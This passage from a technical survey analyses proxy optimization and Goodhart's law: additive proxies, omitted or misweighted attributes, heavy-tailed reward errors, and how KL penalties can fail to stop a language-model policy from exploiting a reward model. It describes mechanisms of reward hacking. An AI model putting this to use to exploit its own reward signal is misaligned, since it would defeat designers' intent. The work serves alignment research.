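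If two factors have correlation ρ in training and zero under Q, the mean-square error can grow by a factor of up to 1/(1 − ρ), which is 10 for ρ = 0.9 and 100 for ρ = 0.99. When ρ = 1, as when length and informativeness always match, the growth has no bound.

An optimizer that picks a single option violates the requirement that each factor keep its distribution, so the continuous theorems don't apply. The discrete theorem does apply, but its bound is weak when the optimizer picks rare factor levels. For example, if one in 1,000 training options has the chosen length, the bound on τ is at least 2,000.

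Dong and Ma also prove a negative result. If Q includes options outside the range of P, then under a mild further condition there are two-layer neural networks that agree perfectly on P and behave very differently on Q. A single ReLU unit shows how this can happen. Let two factors run from 0 to 1, with both at 0 in the reference option, and let

D = K × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

D is zero at every option that changes only one factor, but it equals K when both factors are at 1. Additivity excludes this D, while the class of two-layer networks includes it. (Which functions networks actually learn outside their data is an empirical question.)

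Additivity also helps when the training data contain every combination but some are rare. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (Simchowitz, Ajay et al., 2023) studies predictors f(x) + g(y) in which f comes from a simpler class than g. The standard bound multiplies the whole training error by the density ratio for pairs (x, y). The paper's bound multiplies only the error in f, which shrinks faster with more data, by that ratio and multiplies the rest by the smaller density ratio for y alone. The paper also reports that deep networks are more robust to shifts in simple features than in complex ones.

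### Allowing some interaction

If D can also contain terms that depend on two factors at once, the checks must include every pair of levels. The same kind of argument as before then gives a bound of (2d² − 4d + 1)ε at any combination of d factors. For ten factors this is 161ε, compared with 19ε for an additive D.

*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) gives an example of what "every pair" requires. In one task, a cue determines which of two features a learner should respond to. The correct response is a sum of two terms, each depending on the cue and one feature. A learner that adds up such terms can handle two features it has never seen together if it has seen each with that cue, but it can't handle a feature it has never seen with that cue, even if it has seen the feature with another cue that means the same thing.

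If the interactions have a simple form, fewer pairs are enough. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) studies functions that are a sum of separate terms, one for each factor, plus a low-degree polynomial that mixes factors. It proves that agreement carries over to new combinations for polynomials up to degree 2, which allows a term like x₁x₂. The proof requires that the model already represents each factor separately on the training data and that the training region is "regular closed", which rules out data that lie along thin lines. Checks that change one factor at a time from a reference at zero lie along such lines, and x₁x₂ is zero on all of them.

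The theorem assumes exact agreement, but small errors on the cases people have judged can allow much larger errors on new combinations. Suppose the error is D(x₁, x₂) = D₁(x₁) + D₂(x₂) + kx₁x₂, and people have judged each factor alone from 0 to 1 but the two together only up to h. If the error is at most ε in every judged case, then k is at most 4ε/h², and the error with both factors at 1 is at most (4/h² + 1)ε. This bound is 17ε for h = 0.5 and 401ε for h = 0.1.

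*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for compositional generalization and verifies the proof in the Lean 4 theorem prover. The network's computation must follow the same steps as the true computation. At each intermediate step, the network's internal values must correspond one to one with those of the true computation on the training data. The training data must contain every input that any single step will receive later.

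Li's example is a function of three bits, (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ x₃, where ⊕ outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. A network can learn this from six of the eight possible inputs, without seeing 100 or 110, because those six give each of the two steps all four possible pairs of bits. The function is far from additive, so additivity isn't the only structure that lets a network extrapolate to new combinations. But if V multiplies length by quality in one step, the data must contain every pair of length and quality, which leaves no new pairs to extrapolate to. An additive proxy avoids this requirement because designers build in the addition, so the network doesn't have to learn it. The necessity half of Li's theorem assumes that the data meet this requirement or an equivalent one, so it doesn't rule out such built-in structure.

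*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) presents a method for predicting interactions, such as those between drugs, from data in which only one factor at a time is active. The method uses the whole distribution of responses instead of only the average. Suppose the response is exp(x₁ + x₂ + noise). When only one factor is active, the average response fits both this formula and an additive one proportional to exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) − 1. But when both factors are at 1, the first formula gives an average 7.4 times its value at x₁ = x₂ = 0, and the additive one gives 4.4 times. The two can be distinguished by the spread of responses as x₁ goes from 0 to 1, which grows by a factor of 2.7 under the first formula but stays the same under an additive formula with noise added at the end.

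The method therefore needs noise inside the interaction, and the interaction part must either always rise or always fall as the noise increases. Labelers' careless mistakes are more like noise added at the end, which carries no information about interactions. Each interaction must also be a function of a weighted sum of the factors. Šola and colleagues acknowledge that their neural-network implementation doesn't enforce all the assumptions, and that it is hard to tell from one-factor data whether the number of interaction terms matters.

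### Length times quality

Health economists often value a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, the number of years a patient lives multiplied by the quality of those years. Take a patient who would live ten years at quality 0.5 without treatment. People judge outcomes with 0 to 40 years at quality 0.5, and outcomes with ten years at qualities from 0 to 1. The additive proxy

U = 0.5 × years + 10 × quality − 5

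matches V = years × quality exactly on all of them.

| Treatment | Years | Quality | V | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Comfort care | 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Aggressive treatment | 40 | 0.1 | 4 | 16 | +12 |

The optimizer picks the aggressive treatment, which is worse than no treatment, and the value loss is 5. D equals −(years − 10) × (quality − 0.5), so it is zero when either factor is at its reference level and largest when both are extreme. A joint check only a tenth as far from the reference level in each factor, at 13 years and quality 0.46, would show an error of just 0.12.

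If a treatment offering 40 years at quality 0.9 were also available, the optimizer would pick it and lose nothing, although U would be 12 below V. The harm comes from options that are very good in one respect and very bad in another, and it gets worse with more factors. Suppose V is the product of ten factors that all equal 1 in the reference option. If nine of them double and the tenth falls to 0, the additive proxy rises from 1 to 9 while V falls to 0.

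Designers who know that V is a product can calculate the value of the aggressive treatment from three other values. They multiply the value of 40 years at quality 0.5 by the value of ten years at quality 0.1, then divide by the value of the reference, which gives 20 × 1/5 = 4. In *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang extend this idea to sums of many products. They divide the grid of combinations into four blocks and recover the fourth from the other three. Every feature that matters in the fourth block must also appear in the first, which contains the reference option in this example. The method could entirely miss a second product that is zero throughout the first block. Dividing by a small reference value also magnifies any error in the judgments.

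### Are human values additive?

G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and called such wholes organic unities. He thought that an unseen beautiful object and bare consciousness are each worth little, but that consciousness of a beautiful object is worth a great deal. He also thought that deserved pain could make a situation containing wickedness better, even though pain and wickedness are both bad in themselves. In Moore's account, the value of a situation is the sum of the values of its parts plus a further value, positive or negative, that belongs to the combination. If U includes only the sum, then D at new combinations is this further value.

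Shelly Kagan's "The Additive Fallacy" (1988) objects to a way philosophers test moral principles. They often vary one factor between two otherwise identical cases, then assume that it makes the same difference in every other case. But killing may be worse than letting die when the victim is innocent, for example, and no worse when the victim is an attacker and the killing is in self-defence. The objection also closely fits one-at-a-time checks of a value proxy.

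The case for additivity comes mainly from separability. A group of factors is separable if preferences about them don't depend on the levels of the other factors. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that if at least three factors matter, preferences are continuous and every group of factors is separable, value can be written on some scale as a sum of terms, one for each factor. That scale may not be the one designers started with. For example, if V is a product of positive factors, its logarithm is a sum. Fitting U to log V would make the additive bounds valid, and the option that maximizes log V also maximizes V because taking logarithms doesn't change the ranking.

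No such scale exists if quality of life can be negative. More years are better for someone whose life is good and worse for someone in unrelievable agony, so preferences about length reverse depending on quality, and changing the scale can't remove that.

Separability is more plausible between people than within a life. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit objected to judging populations by average welfare because whether to have a child would then depend on how well off the ancient Egyptians were. If people's lives are separable in this way, total value could be a sum over people even if the welfare in each life is the product of its length and quality. Designers would then need to check every pair of length and quality for one person, but not every combination of lives. Within a life, David Velleman argued in "Well-Being and Time" (1991) that a life that improves can be better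 than one that declines, even if both contain the same total momentary welfare.

People who care about equality reject separability between lives too, because they think that how much a gain to one person matters can depend on what others have. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome defends separability by treating unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it, so that it counts as part of that person's welfare. This may well be the right view of fairness, but it makes the additive bound harder to use, because each person's factor now includes how their share compares with everyone else's. A plan that made a few people vastly better off than the rest would produce levels of unfairness that no judged option contained, and the bound doesn't cover new levels.

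## Wrong trade-offs, and the shape of the options

Designers may know roughly what people care about and still leave something out of a proxy or weight the parts wrongly. If the parts rose and fell together in the training data, the mistake doesn't show there. How much harm it does later depends largely on which combinations of the parts an optimizer can produce.

### Missing attributes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world by a list of attributes that people value. V is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. The proxy U is strictly increasing in the attributes it includes, but it omits at least one. Resources are limited, so a cost function, also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, must not exceed zero. Each attribute has a minimum value.

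They prove that if an optimizer of U settles on a state, every attribute that U omits is at its floor there. If an omitted attribute were above its floor, lowering it a little would free resources without changing U. The optimizer could then use those resources to increase an attribute that U includes. That would raise U, so the original state could not have had the highest U.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a recommendation system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value, V, is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If no attribute can be negative, V is highest at 20, with 5 of each attribute. An optimizer whose proxy adds up only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, so V is about 14.1. When they simulated this system, V rose at first, then levelled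 off and fell.

A NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) remarked that the paper's results depend heavily on its assumptions of strict increase. These assumptions exclude attributes that support one another. For example, if rested employees get more done, cutting their rest doesn't make more output possible, so an optimizer of output alone has no reason to reduce rest to its minimum.

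An omitted attribute at its floor may also do little harm if the floor is high. A second theorem gives a condition under which the harm has no limit. Suppose that for every number u, the feasible states with true value at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that any large enough change to the world is either infeasible or bad. One state in this set has the highest U. The swap from the first proof turns it into a feasible state with an even higher U, provided the omitted attribute can still fall. The feasible state that maximizes U must therefore have a true value below u. Since u can be any number, a low enough floor makes the outcome arbitrarily bad.

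Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, x and y, and the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. V is x + y, and the proxy counts only x. If designers write the proxy as U = 2x, it equals V on any data where x = y. V is highest, at 6.6, when x = y = 3.32.

| Floor for y | Optimizer's point (x, y) | V there | Value loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 2.4 |
| −10 | (4.32, −10) | −5.7 | 12.3 |
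| −100 | (4.32, −100) | −95.7 | 102.3 |

Neth objects that the second theorem only describes what would happen if the floors were low. With a floor of 0, optimization starting from x = y = 2 raises V from 4 to 4.25, although starting from x = y = 3 it lowers V from 6. The theorem's condition also excludes every V that has a lower limit. But if we use an S-shaped curve to squeeze x + y into the range from 0 to 1, the ranking of states doesn't change, so the optimizer still ends up at a poor state.

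Neth suggests two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: every feasible state with the highest V has some omitted attribute above its floor. The optimizer's point is then not the best state, and some value loss is certain.
- Actual Balance: some omitted attribute is above its floor now, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Optimization then ends up making things worse than they are.

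An academic department that maximizes its number of papers would satisfy Actual Balance if no number of papers could make up for their having minimal significance. This condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, given the swap theorem, but people can judge whether it holds without predicting which state the optimizer will reach. We can't tell from either condition how large the loss is.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. If the optimizer can hold the omitted attributes fixed, designers can write a U that equals V at every state the optimizer can still reach. Alternatively, they can keep updating the proxy to cover the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources. Short steps that waste no resources then raise V. But another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that finding those attributes requires knowing V, and that holding everything else fixed can itself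 be harmful. For example, an agent that had to keep a growing tree at the same height would have to keep cutting it.

### Wrong weights

Neth also points out that omission is only one way for a proxy to be wrong. People may know every attribute but not the weights, so they use an unweighted sum. Or they may use another quantity that they believe is correlated with what they value. The swap argument applies to correlated quantities. If people value only x and the proxy is y, optimization still drives x to its floor. But the argument doesn't apply to a proxy that only has the wrong weights, because that proxy omits nothing.

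Cross and colleagues model this case with U and V that are both continuous and strictly increasing in all the same attributes, and differ only in how they trade one attribute against another. Optimizing such a proxy always leads to the Pareto frontier, the states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. At any other state, the optimizer could increase U by raising one attribute without lowering the rest.

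However, the frontier may include very poor states. Cross and colleagues prove that, for a bounded feasible set, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when some state on the frontier has a V of η or less. Their proof shows how to construct, for any frontier state, a proxy that scores it above every other feasible state. With two attributes, let the chosen state have amounts p and q, and score every state by the smaller of (first attribute − p) and (second attribute − q). The chosen state scores 0. Every other feasible state has less of at least one attribute, so it scores below 0. This score isn't strictly increasing, because raising only the larger difference doesn't change it. They fix this by bending the score's level curves slightly, keeping the bend small enough near the chosen state that the curve through it still touches the feasible set only there.

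They give the example of a restaurant run by an agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The proxy may still lead it to buy the cheapest ingredients, serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

### The same error on different feasible sets

Let a and b be the amounts of two attributes, neither of which can be negative, with

V = 2a + b and U = a + 2b.

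The error D = b − a has the same formula for any feasible set, and its largest absolute value is 1 on each of the sets below. The general bound, twice the uniform error, is therefore 2 in every case.

| Feasible set | Best option (a, b) | Optimizer's point (a, b) | Best V | V at optimizer's point | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit square | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 0% |
| Quarter disc, a² + b² ≤ 1 | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.89) | 2.24 | 1.79 | 20% |
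| Triangle, a + b ≤ 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 50% |

On the square, the frontier is a single point, so every proxy that increases in both attributes leads to the best option. Cross and colleagues call such sets "sturdy" and consider them unnatural. In a sturdy set, the attributes never compete, as when a repair makes a machine both faster and safer. On the quarter disc, the worst frontier point is (0, 1), where V = 1, so some increasing proxy could lose 55%. On the triangle, the proxy above already leads to the worst frontier point.

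The option that U leads to is not the worst feasible one, because (0, 0) is worth nothing. Cross and colleagues prove that a proxy of this kind can be totally catastrophic, for some V, only if the feasible set has a state that is neither better in every respect nor worse in every respect than any other state. They illustrate this with a thin rhombus. If its corners are (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6), (1, 0) and (0.4, 0.4), the same U leads to (0, 1), which is now the worst option available. Wherever an agent can waste resources, a state with less of everything exists, so total catastrophe of this kind is impossible, although the worst frontier state may be nearly as bad.

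On a curved frontier, the loss grows gradually with the error in the weights. On the quarter disc, if the weights of U are at an angle θ to those of V (and remain positive), the share of value lost is 1 − cos θ. That is 0.4% for 5°, 6% for 20° and 20% for the 37° in the table. *Risk Bounds and Calibration* proves a general version.

*Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) shows that if the feasible set has a smooth, rounded boundary and both lists of weights are scaled to length one, the value loss is at most a constant times the squared difference between the scaled lists. A rounded boundary limits how far the chosen point moves when the weights change direction, and close to the best point, V falls only with the square of the distance moved.

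On a feasible set with flat sides, the chosen point stays at one corner until the weights turn far enough, then jumps to another. On the triangle, an error of up to 18° in the direction of U causes no loss, and any larger error causes a 50% loss. A 15° error therefore causes a smaller loss on the triangle than on the disc, but a 20° error causes a far larger one.

Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026), in *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization*, show that these jumps average out over many problems. Suppose people's true value on the triangle is a + tb, where t varies evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 from case to case, and the proxy always overestimates t by 0.1. The optimizer picks the wrong corner only when t is between 0.9 and 1. It loses 0.05 on average in those cases, which are a tenth of the total, so the average loss over all cases is 0.005. Halving the proxy's error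 would divide that overall loss by four. But this average is little help to designers who face one V and one very large decision.

Very flat feasible sets are the most sensitive to wrong trade-offs. In Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, each option is a way of dividing the agent's time among the states. The agent can spend all its time at the instrumental goal but at most about 1% at the terminal goal, so the feasible set is a triangle about a hundred times wider than it is high. The proxy's weights point only about 3° away from the true ones, but optimizing the proxy gives the agent the worst true average reward instead of the best. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an AI therapist could face similar options. It can earn the reward for curing a patient only once, because the patient then leaves, but it can earn the reward for a patient resisting a compulsion for one minute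 many times with the same patient.

### Curvature in the values

V itself may also be curved, so that people want a moderate amount of something. Suppose V is strongly concave with modulus m on a convex feasible set, which means that for any options x and y,

V(y) ≤ V(x) + ∇V(x)·(y − x) − (m/2)|y − x|².

Here ∇V is the gradient, the list of slopes of V in each direction. As before, b is the truly best option and c is the point the optimizer chooses. Suppose c lies in the interior of the feasible set, U and V are differentiable at c, and the gradient of D at c has length at most δ.

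1. Since c maximizes U and is not at an edge, ∇U(c) = 0. Because V = U − D, it follows that ∇V(c) = −∇D(c), so V has a slope of at most δ at c.
2. Let r be the distance from c to b. Strong concavity gives V(b) − V(c) ≤ δr − (m/2)r².
3. The right-hand side is largest at r = δ/m, where it equals δ²/(2m).

The value loss is therefore at most δ²/(2m). Suppose the value of a room temperature T is 1 − 0.05(T − 20)², so that m = 0.1, and the proxy slightly favours warmth, with D = 0.05(T − 20). The optimizer picks 20.5 degrees and loses 0.0125, which equals the bound. Doubling the error in slope moves the choice to 21 degrees and quadruples the loss.

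Only the slope of D at c matters here, not its size. Designers can estimate that slope after the search by asking people whether small changes to c would be improvements, though this takes many questions when there are many directions to try. The same bound also holds without the interior assumption if c is at an edge of a convex set, because moving towards b can't raise U at first.

The research note *Formalizing the fragility of values* makes the same point informally: with something like a convex loss function, a small change in the parameters moves the optimum and its value only slightly. The note contrasts this with flipping the sign of V, a one-bit change that produces the worst outcome. The flipped sign doesn't contradict the bound, because the optimizer then goes to the edge of the feasible set, where D has twice the slope of V, so δ is large.

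The drug example with the lethal threshold shows that strong concavity is essential. At the dose the optimizer picks, the value loss is large, but the slope of V is close to zero because nearby doses are just as lethal. People who checked only small changes to the dose would therefore find nothing to improve.

### Large moves and large losses

A large move in the chosen option need not mean a large loss. If V = 1.01a + b and U = a + 1.01b on the triangle, the optimizer goes to the opposite corner and loses just 0.01. The same can happen in the interior. Under the assumptions of the curvature bound, c is at most δ/m away from b, and that distance can be large when V is nearly flat:

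| m | δ | Largest move | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.005 |

Conversely, a small move can lose almost all the value, as raising the dose from 1.1 to 1.3 does in the drug example. People therefore can't tell whether an optimized plan is much worse than what they would have chosen just from how different it looks.

Strong concavity is most plausible for quantities that people want in moderation, such as temperature, salt or the length of a summary. It is less plausible for wealth or knowledge, where the gains may shrink towards zero without ever becoming losses, and it fails for values with several separate peaks. A small slope of D is plausible where people have judged options on every side of c, but is largely a guess elsewhere. The frontier is likely to be curved when each further gain in one attribute requires giving up more of another.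 It is straight when a fixed budget buys both at constant prices.

### When technology adds options

All these conditions depend on the feasible set, which technology can enlarge. Suppose separate technical limits keep a and b at or below 1, so the options form the unit square. With V = 2a + b and U = a + 2b, the optimizer picks (1, 1), where U and V both equal 3. Then a new process lets people convert a into b one for one, which adds every option with a ≤ 1 and a + b ≤ 2. The optimizer moves to (0, 2), which raises U from 3 to 4 but lowers V from 3 to 2.

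Adding options while keeping the old ones can't lower the highest available V, so an optimizer of V never does worse, but an optimizer of U can end up with a lower V even if U was harmless before. Technology can also lower the floors that limit the damage from an omitted attribute. In Neth's example, lowering the floor for y from 0 to −10 reduces V from 4.25 to −5.7 at the point that the optimizer of U chooses.

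The curvature bound offers little protection here. Take the same V for room temperature, but let the error be D = 0.005(T − 20)³. Between 17 and 23 degrees, D is never more than 0.135 in absolute value. If the heating can reach at most 28 degrees, the optimizer picks exactly 20 and loses nothing. If a stronger heater can reach 35, the optimizer picks 35, where U is 6.6 and V is −10.25. V is as concave as before, but the slope of D at 35 degrees is about 3.4, so the bound only limits the loss to about 57, while the actual loss is 11.25. The proxy is the same in both cases, and checking it near 20 degrees would not have revealed the problem.

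Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that greater capability has this effect quite generally. They give conditions under which almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless designers supply an impractically large amount of information about their values. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, and an agent with suitably limited capabilities produces valuable outcomes. Their example is a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. If it acted at random, almost none of its changes would be accepted, so it could do little damage.

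Their argument concerns settings where optimizing an arbitrary objective would lead to outcomes worth close to nothing, while an uninformed agent would leave most of the present value intact. This is plausible for an agent that can rearrange much of the world, but much less so for one that can only choose among tolerable options.

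## When the error is random: light and heavy tails

The bounds so far limit the error at every feasible option. A statistical approach requires less. It treats options as random draws from a base distribution, such as a language model's answers before any optimization, and treats the error D as noise added to V. Optimization then keeps only the options with high U. Whether raising the cutoff for U increases the average V of the remaining options depends largely on how often very large errors occur.

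### Light and heavy tails

The upper tail of D is the probability P(D > x) for large x. D is heavy-tailed if this probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(sx) × P(D > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive s. Otherwise D is light-tailed. Bounded, normal and exponential errors have light tails. Log-normal errors have heavy tails, and so do errors that follow a power law, such as P(D > x) = x⁻³ for x above 1.

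If a normal error with standard deviation 1 exceeds 4, the chance that it also exceeds 5 is less than 1%. For the power law that chance is 51%.

### The normal case

Suppose V and D are independent and normal, with mean zero and variances a and b. An option with U = u has value v only if its error is u − v. The probability density of that combination is proportional to exp(−v²/2a − (u − v)²/2b), which is a normal curve in v with its peak where v/a = (u − v)/b. Solving for v gives

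E[V | U = u] = u × a/(a + b).

More selection therefore always helps on average, even if the proxy is mostly noise. With a = 1 and b = 4, the option with the highest proxy value has an average V of 1.45 when selected from 1,000 options and 2.17 when selected from a million.

This is good news about V but doesn't bound D(c). The average error at the chosen option is 5.8 with a thousand options and 8.7 with a million. The value loss also grows, from 1.8 to 2.7, because the true best of a million options is better than that of a thousand. Results about tails show whether optimization improves on the base distribution, which is a weaker guarantee than getting close to the best option.

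### Why heavy tails undo selection

Suppose half of all options are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and D is independent of V. If we keep the options with U ≥ t, a worthless option passes when D ≥ t and a valuable one when D ≥ t − 1. The average V of the options we keep is therefore

P(D ≥ t − 1) / [P(D ≥ t − 1) + P(D ≥ t)].

| Threshold t | Normal error (standard deviation 1) | Exponential error (mean 1) | Power-law error (tail x⁻³) |
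|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

With normal errors, an option worth 1 more is far more likely to pass a high threshold. With power-law errors, the extra 1 hardly matters, because an error that reaches 99 usually reaches 100 too. Selection then favors options with large errors, and the average V returns to its starting value of 0.5.

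Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this under three conditions, besides independence:

- V has a finite average.
- D is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. The sum of two independent errors exceeds a large x about twice as often as a single error does, so a large total usually comes from one huge error.
- The tail of V is lighter than that of D by more than a factor of t. Formally, tᵖ × P(V > t)/P(D > t) goes to zero for some p above 1.

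The average V of options with U ≥ t then returns to the average over all options as t grows, because a high U is much more likely to come from a single huge error than from a huge V or from a moderately high V and D together. If instead P(D > t + 1)/P(D > t) goes to zero, as it does for normal errors, and V has a finite average but no upper limit, the average V of the selected options grows without limit. Exponential errors satisfy neither theorem's conditions.

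Bayesian statisticians knew a related result much earlier. *Hellinger Distance and Bayesian Non-Parametrics* (2013) recounts that Dawid gave conditions in 1973 under which an extreme observation leaves an estimate at its prior expectation. A reasoner who knows that errors have heavy tails treats an extreme measurement as an error and ignores it, but an optimizer of U acts on it.

Kwa and colleagues call the failure "catastrophic Goodhart", although the result is only as bad as not selecting at all. It can't be worse when the error is independent of true value, because an option worth v passes with probability P(D ≥ t − v), which never falls as v rises. A threshold on U therefore can't favour low values over high ones.

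### Weak, strong and benign Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the correlation between U and V among the options with the highest U. They call Goodhart's law weak if strong selection brings this correlation to about zero, and strong if it makes the correlation negative. They also assume independence for most of their results.

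If V is uniform between 0 and 1 and D is exponential, the correlation is exactly zero beyond some threshold, and the average V levels off (at 0.90 when D averages 0.1). If both are normal, the correlation also goes to zero, but very slowly. When V and D have equal variance, the correlation is 0.71 over all options and about 0.19 among the top millionth. The average V in that top millionth is still 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, so selection can still work as the correlation falls toward zero.

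A power-law error makes the correlation negative. An option with a low V needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and a power-law error known to exceed x overshoots it by an amount proportional to x. The options that pass by the widest margin therefore tend to be the worse ones. Take V uniform again, an error with tail exponent 2.5, and a correlation of 0.99 between U and V over all options. The average V then changes with selection as follows:

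| Options kept | Average V |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| Top 3.5% | 0.97 |
| Top 0.26% | 0.88 |
| Top 1 in 18,000 | 0.64 |
| Top 1 in 2.2 million | 0.52 |

A correlation of 0.99 thus doesn't make strong selection safe. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, at this correlation, keeping fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive. In this example, stricter selection helps until only about the top 3.5% are kept, so their figure is better treated as a warning than as an estimate of the threshold.

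When V and the error both follow power laws, the correlation among the top options goes to 1 if V has the heavier tail. If the error has the heavier tail, the correlation eventually turns negative, though in one of their examples this happens only at about the top 1 in 4 million. They could not analyse log-normal errors mathematically. In their simulation with a uniform V, the average V rose, fell and then rose again. The theorem of Kwa and colleagues implies that this second rise can't last, because log-normal errors are subexponential and V is bounded.

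Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define the terms differently, mostly by what happens to V itself:

| Term | Correlation among selected options | Average V under strong selection |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Goes to its maximum |
| Benign | Goes to zero | Goes to its maximum |
| Weak | Any | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
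| Strong | Any | Goes to its minimum |

The normal case is benign in this scheme. The power-law example in the table above is strong by the earlier definition but weak by this one, because V returns to its average rather than falling to its minimum.

### Errors that depend on value

Majka and El-Mhamdi introduced these definitions to study errors that aren't independent of V. If V and D are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, the average V of options with U above a high threshold m is about

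m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

They assume that V varies more than D, which makes this positive. Without that assumption it can be negative. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, V falls by a quarter of a unit for each unit U rises. But a + c is the covariance of U and V over all options, so a proxy that fails this way is already negatively correlated with V before selection, and ordinary checks would reveal it.

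Their other example has no such safeguard. V is exponential with mean 1, and large errors are more likely at options with low V, so that D follows a power law overall. As the threshold rises, the average V goes to zero, the lowest possible value. They find that V falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, but this is because they compare tails at the same threshold, which fewer options pass when the tail is lighter. If one compares the same share of options, the difference disappears. Among the top 0.1%, the average V is about 0.001 whatever the tail exponent.

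El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that dependence between the error and V can do unlimited damage. In their construction, V has no lower limit. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of V, but its tail is heavier where V is lower. The average V then falls without limit as selection gets stronger. Checking the error's mean and variance at every value of V would not reveal the problem.

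Light tails are not enough either. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V is normal with variance 1, and the error D is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 but zero otherwise. Options outside that range pass a high threshold only if V itself exceeds it, so nearly everything that passes comes from inside the range. Kwa and colleagues say the average V of the options that pass approaches 0 as the threshold rises. It actually approaches 1, because options near the top of the range pass more often, but their conclusion still holds. If the error had been equally noisy everywhere, the average V would have risen without limit, so making the proxy perfect for the best options removed that gain.

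### Why a KL penalty may not help

Designers who train a language model on a proxy usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the base policy, hoping to keep the model's outputs where the proxy is reliable. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail completely if U is heavy-tailed under the base policy. However high the target for the expected value of U, and however small the limit on KL divergence, some policy satisfies both.

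To build one, pick a high score t and raise the probability of outputs that score above t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the average score. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) × log(1/P(U > t)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

Suppose P(U > t) = t⁻³ under the base policy:

| Outputs made more likely | Their old probability | Their new probability | Gain in average U | KL cost (nats) |
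|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| Scores above 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

The new policy behaves like the old one except for a rare output that the proxy enormously overrates. If V is light-tailed, its average can hardly change when the KL divergence is this small, so almost all of the gain in the proxy's average comes from error.

Normal scores don't allow this. With standard deviation 1, a budget of 0.15 nats permits a gain of at most 0.55, from the limit σ√(2K) that Aouad and colleagues derive for true rewards. They bound the gain by K/s + sσ²/2 for any positive s, then choose the s that minimizes this bound. The second term is finite because the average of e^(sU) is finite for normal scores. For heavy-tailed scores that average is infinite, so the argument gives no bound.

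A KL penalty works well when the error D is light-tailed and independent of the true value V. If the penalty has weight w, the best policy multiplies each output's probability by e^(U/w), which equals e^(V/w) × e^(D/w), and then rescales. Because V and D are independent, the second factor adds to the KL divergence but doesn't affect the distribution of V. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V has no upper limit, its average under these conditions grows without limit as w goes to zero.

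Their negative theorem shows that bad low-KL policies exist, but not that training finds them. They think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow during training, and they note that a bounded reward prevents the failure. But a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to avoid enormous losses. Squeezing U into a fixed range also doesn't help with best-of-n sampling, which depends only on how U ranks the samples.

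Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested the effect of the scale directly. They raised a reward model's scores to powers between six and ten, keeping the signs, which leaves the ranking intact but makes the tails heavy. Under a KL penalty, training on these scores first raised and then sharply lowered the score from a stronger reward model that they used as a stand-in for true value. (Penalties that react more strongly to large density ratios, such as chi-squared divergence, can prevent the failure.)

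### Tails measured on reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed, as did Pythia's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats, so the theorem's exploit of gaining a high average score with little divergence wasn't available.

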